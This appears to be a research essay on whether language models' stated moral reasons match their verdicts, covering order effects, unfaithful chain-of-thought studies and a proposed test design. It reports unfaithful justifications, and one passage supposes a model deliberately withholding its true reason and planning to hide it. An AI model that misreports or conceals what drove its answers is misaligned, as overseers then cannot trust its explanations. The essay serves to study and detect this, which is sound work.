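Asking for reasons before the verdict can change the verdict. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B posts from "Am I the Asshole?". On 100 unedited posts, 22.8% of the verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves first, while verdicts varied in 8.3% of cases when the models answered the same question three times.

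This comparison probably overstates the effect of order. The 100 posts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the ambiguous kinds on which models are least consistent. The 8.3% comes from a sample made up mostly of clearer cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave the models the posts with no instructions, and 55% of the verdicts changed. But another model sorted these free-form replies into verdicts, and two human raters agreed on only 66% of such replies.

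A researcher who collects verdicts in one format and reasons in another may be collecting reasons for a different verdict. Whether the reasons come before or after the verdict can also affect their quality. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that earlier models tended to give wrong reasons after a wrong answer, even when they could reason correctly before answering.

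The kind of moral reasoning models give seems to depend less on how the question is asked. Kasat and colleagues asked models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, and the average Kohlberg stage of the responses didn't differ significantly among the three prompts. Since models appeal to universal principles under all three, such an appeal is weak evidence of what guided a particular verdict.

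### When the cases change the principle

People's answers to a general question can depend on the cases they have just judged. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, philosophers were more likely to endorse double effect if they had judged the switch case before the push case. People who first condemn the push tend to condemn turning the switch too, but people who first accept the switch don't usually accept the push. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a general pattern in which order affects verdicts only on normally acceptable acts, and only when they come straight after a case people judged unacceptable.

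Philosophers who had judged the two cases alike had no difference for double effect to explain, and fewer of them endorsed it. Ethics specialists' endorsements were no more stable. Among ethicists with doctorates, 62% endorsed the doctrine when the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to encourage different verdicts, compared with 29% when the arrangement encouraged equal verdicts. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* concludes that philosophical skill lies less in applying principles consistently than in choosing principles to rationalise verdicts.

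One reader of that blog post objected that drawing principles from judgments about cases may be the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that such a principle can be true and well defended. But if people's support for it shifts with something as irrelevant as the order of the cases, it probably wasn't guiding their judgments.

However, the 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not reproduce the earlier finding that the order of cases affects whether philosophers endorse the doctrine of double effect. In it, 59% endorsed the doctrine after judging the switch case first and 62% after judging it second, although order still changed their verdicts on the cases. Among other differences from the original experiment, participants judged other kinds of puzzle before the question about double effect, and half had to pause and reflect before answering. Only 66 philosophers took part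 under conditions close to the original, too few to show whether the earlier result was a fluke.

The 2015 experiment did find that the content of the cases affected which principles people endorsed. Everyone judged the switch case and either a push like Frank's or a drop by lever like Evan's. Double effect treats the push and the drop alike, yet 60% of non-philosophers endorsed double effect after the push and only 50% after the drop. (Among philosophers, the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.)

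People also saw a larger moral difference between the push and the switch than between the drop and the switch. Physical contact probably widened the gap, but some people then endorsed a principle about intention that seemed to explain it. A stated principle can thus fit someone's verdicts even when a different feature partly caused them.

### When is a model's justification confabulated?

Since human confabulation requires sincerity, *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests only that language models may do something structurally similar. With that qualification, we can reasonably call a model's justification confabulated if it doesn't fit the model's own verdicts and leaves out something known to have influenced them, and if the mismatch persists when researchers repeat the questions.

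A model's justification may not fit its judgment simply because the model misapplied a principle or had a second reason that outweighed it, and it may be incomplete simply because the model kept its answer short. A justification that cites an influence that wasn't there is harder to explain away. In an exploratory test, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) asked models to justify changing their answers for the worse although nobody in the prompt had expressed an opinion. Most of the 3,578 justifications argued for the new answer on its merits, but some appealed to people or a consensus that no prompt had mentioned.

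Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, show how to combine the three conditions. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of factual questions with opposite answers. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, but also answered "no" to the second in 126 of 200. It correctly compared the hemispheres in one answer to the first question, but in one answer to the second it argued that neither place is south of the other in any practical sense because they are on different continents.

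The researchers flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points over ten responses to each. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question, and its errors on the less accurate question had to go the same way. The model's explanations omit the influence of this lean. The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. For the eight models with low rates, the researchers collected 100 responses to each question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

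Arcuschin and colleagues grant that a reworded question might lead the model to recall different facts, which would explain some mismatches without any bias towards "yes" or "no". They also treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

A model's inconsistent answers are hard to interpret unless each question is asked several times. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) had Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B answer three versions of a scenario from the standpoint of a single ethical theory. They translated the answers into logical statements and found contradictions in up to 78% of the comparisons. But they compared only one answer to each version, so some of the contradictions may be random variation. Others may be sensible responses to different questions, because the versions raised slightly different moral tensions.

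GPT-5.2's appeal to staying on course in the self-driving-car dilemma meets only the first of the three conditions, because the researchers ran each version just once.

A justification that meets all three conditions could still be a deliberate misreport, where the model has access to the true reason but withholds it. The clearest sign would be a chain of thought in which the model identifies the real influence and plans to hide it. Researchers could also vary who they tell the model will read the explanation, such as a customer or an engineer looking for faults. If the model names the influence only to the engineer, it had access to that information in both cases, but may have left it out for the customer because it seemed irrelevant.

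The model may also have taken "Why?" as a request for the best available defence, as Swati did in the stockings example. Researchers can make this less likely by asking which difference between the stories changed the rating and, separately, whether that difference should matter.

### A design for testing a model

Researchers could adapt the 2006 study to a current model by writing 18 new pairs of stories, six for each of the action, intention and contact principles. The stories should avoid trains, bridges and other familiar settings, so that the model can't just recognise a famous case. In the comments on his blog post, Schwitzgebel calls it almost impossible to vary one feature while holding everything else constant, including how gruesome the deaths are and when they occur, and says that closer matching makes the effects smaller.

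The model would need to rate each story from 1 to 7 many times, each time in a separate conversation so that no rating could influence another. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers to each of their cases, using three wordings, both orders of the options and ten repeats of each combination. With 60 independent ratings of each story and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two stories would be about 0.29 points. The effect of intention in people is only about 0.3 points, so the intention pairs might need more than 60 ratings per story.

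Next, in fresh conversations, the researchers would show the model both stories in a pair, remind it which one it had rated as more permissible, and ask which difference explained the ratings. Only after an open answer would they offer a list of principles. They could add some checks:

- Ask about pairs that the model rated equally, to see how often it explains a difference that doesn't exist.
- Reverse the reminder in some conversations. A model that defends the reversed ratings just as readily is finding reasons for whatever verdict it receives.
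- Include an irrelevant difference, such as the colour of a lever. Freedman and Toni did this with the symmetry of a drug's packaging, which models named as the most important attribute in only about 0.3% of their answers.

The last step would test whether the stated principle predicts new verdicts. The researchers could collect justifications for four of the six pairs that test each principle, hold out the other two, and rotate until every pair had been held out. A predictor given the stated principle but none of the model's ratings would then predict which story in each held-out pair the model rated as less permissible. The researchers would compare its accuracy with and without the principle, as in the measure of simulatability gain. They could also check whether each justification fits the pair it is meant to explain. For example, if the justification for a contact pair cites intention,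 it must be wrong or incomplete, because the two stories don't differ in intention.

Suppose the model gives a sufficient justification in 60% of answers about contact and 32% of answers about intention, as people did. With 100 independent justifications for each principle, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 13 points:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 100) ≈ 0.13

The true difference would then probably lie between 15 and 41 points. But the 100 justifications cover six pairs, about 17 each, and those for the same pair aren't independent. If a story makes the intention principle obvious, the model will probably name it nearly every time. To allow for this, we multiply the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of justifications per pair and ρ measures how alike the answers about one pair are, from 0 (no more alike than answers about different pairs) to 1 (identical).

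| Similarity of answers about one pair (ρ) | Approximate margin with six pairs per principle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 points |
| 0.1 | 21 points |
| 0.2 | 27 points |
| 0.5 | 39 points |

With a similarity of 0.2, a difference would have to be at least 28 points to be distinguishable from zero. Even unlimited repeats would only reduce this margin to about 24 points. Using more stories would help much more, since spreading the same 100 justifications over 50 pairs per principle would reduce the margin to about 15 points. The 18 pairs are enough to try out the method, but a reliable comparison of the three principles would need more.

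If a stated principle predicts the held-out verdicts, it is probably one of the model's operative principles. But the model may have found it by comparing the stories, not through any access to how it judged them. To find out, the researchers could give a different model the same stories and ratings and ask it to explain the ratings. If the second model names the principle just as often, the first model's answers are not evidence of privileged access.
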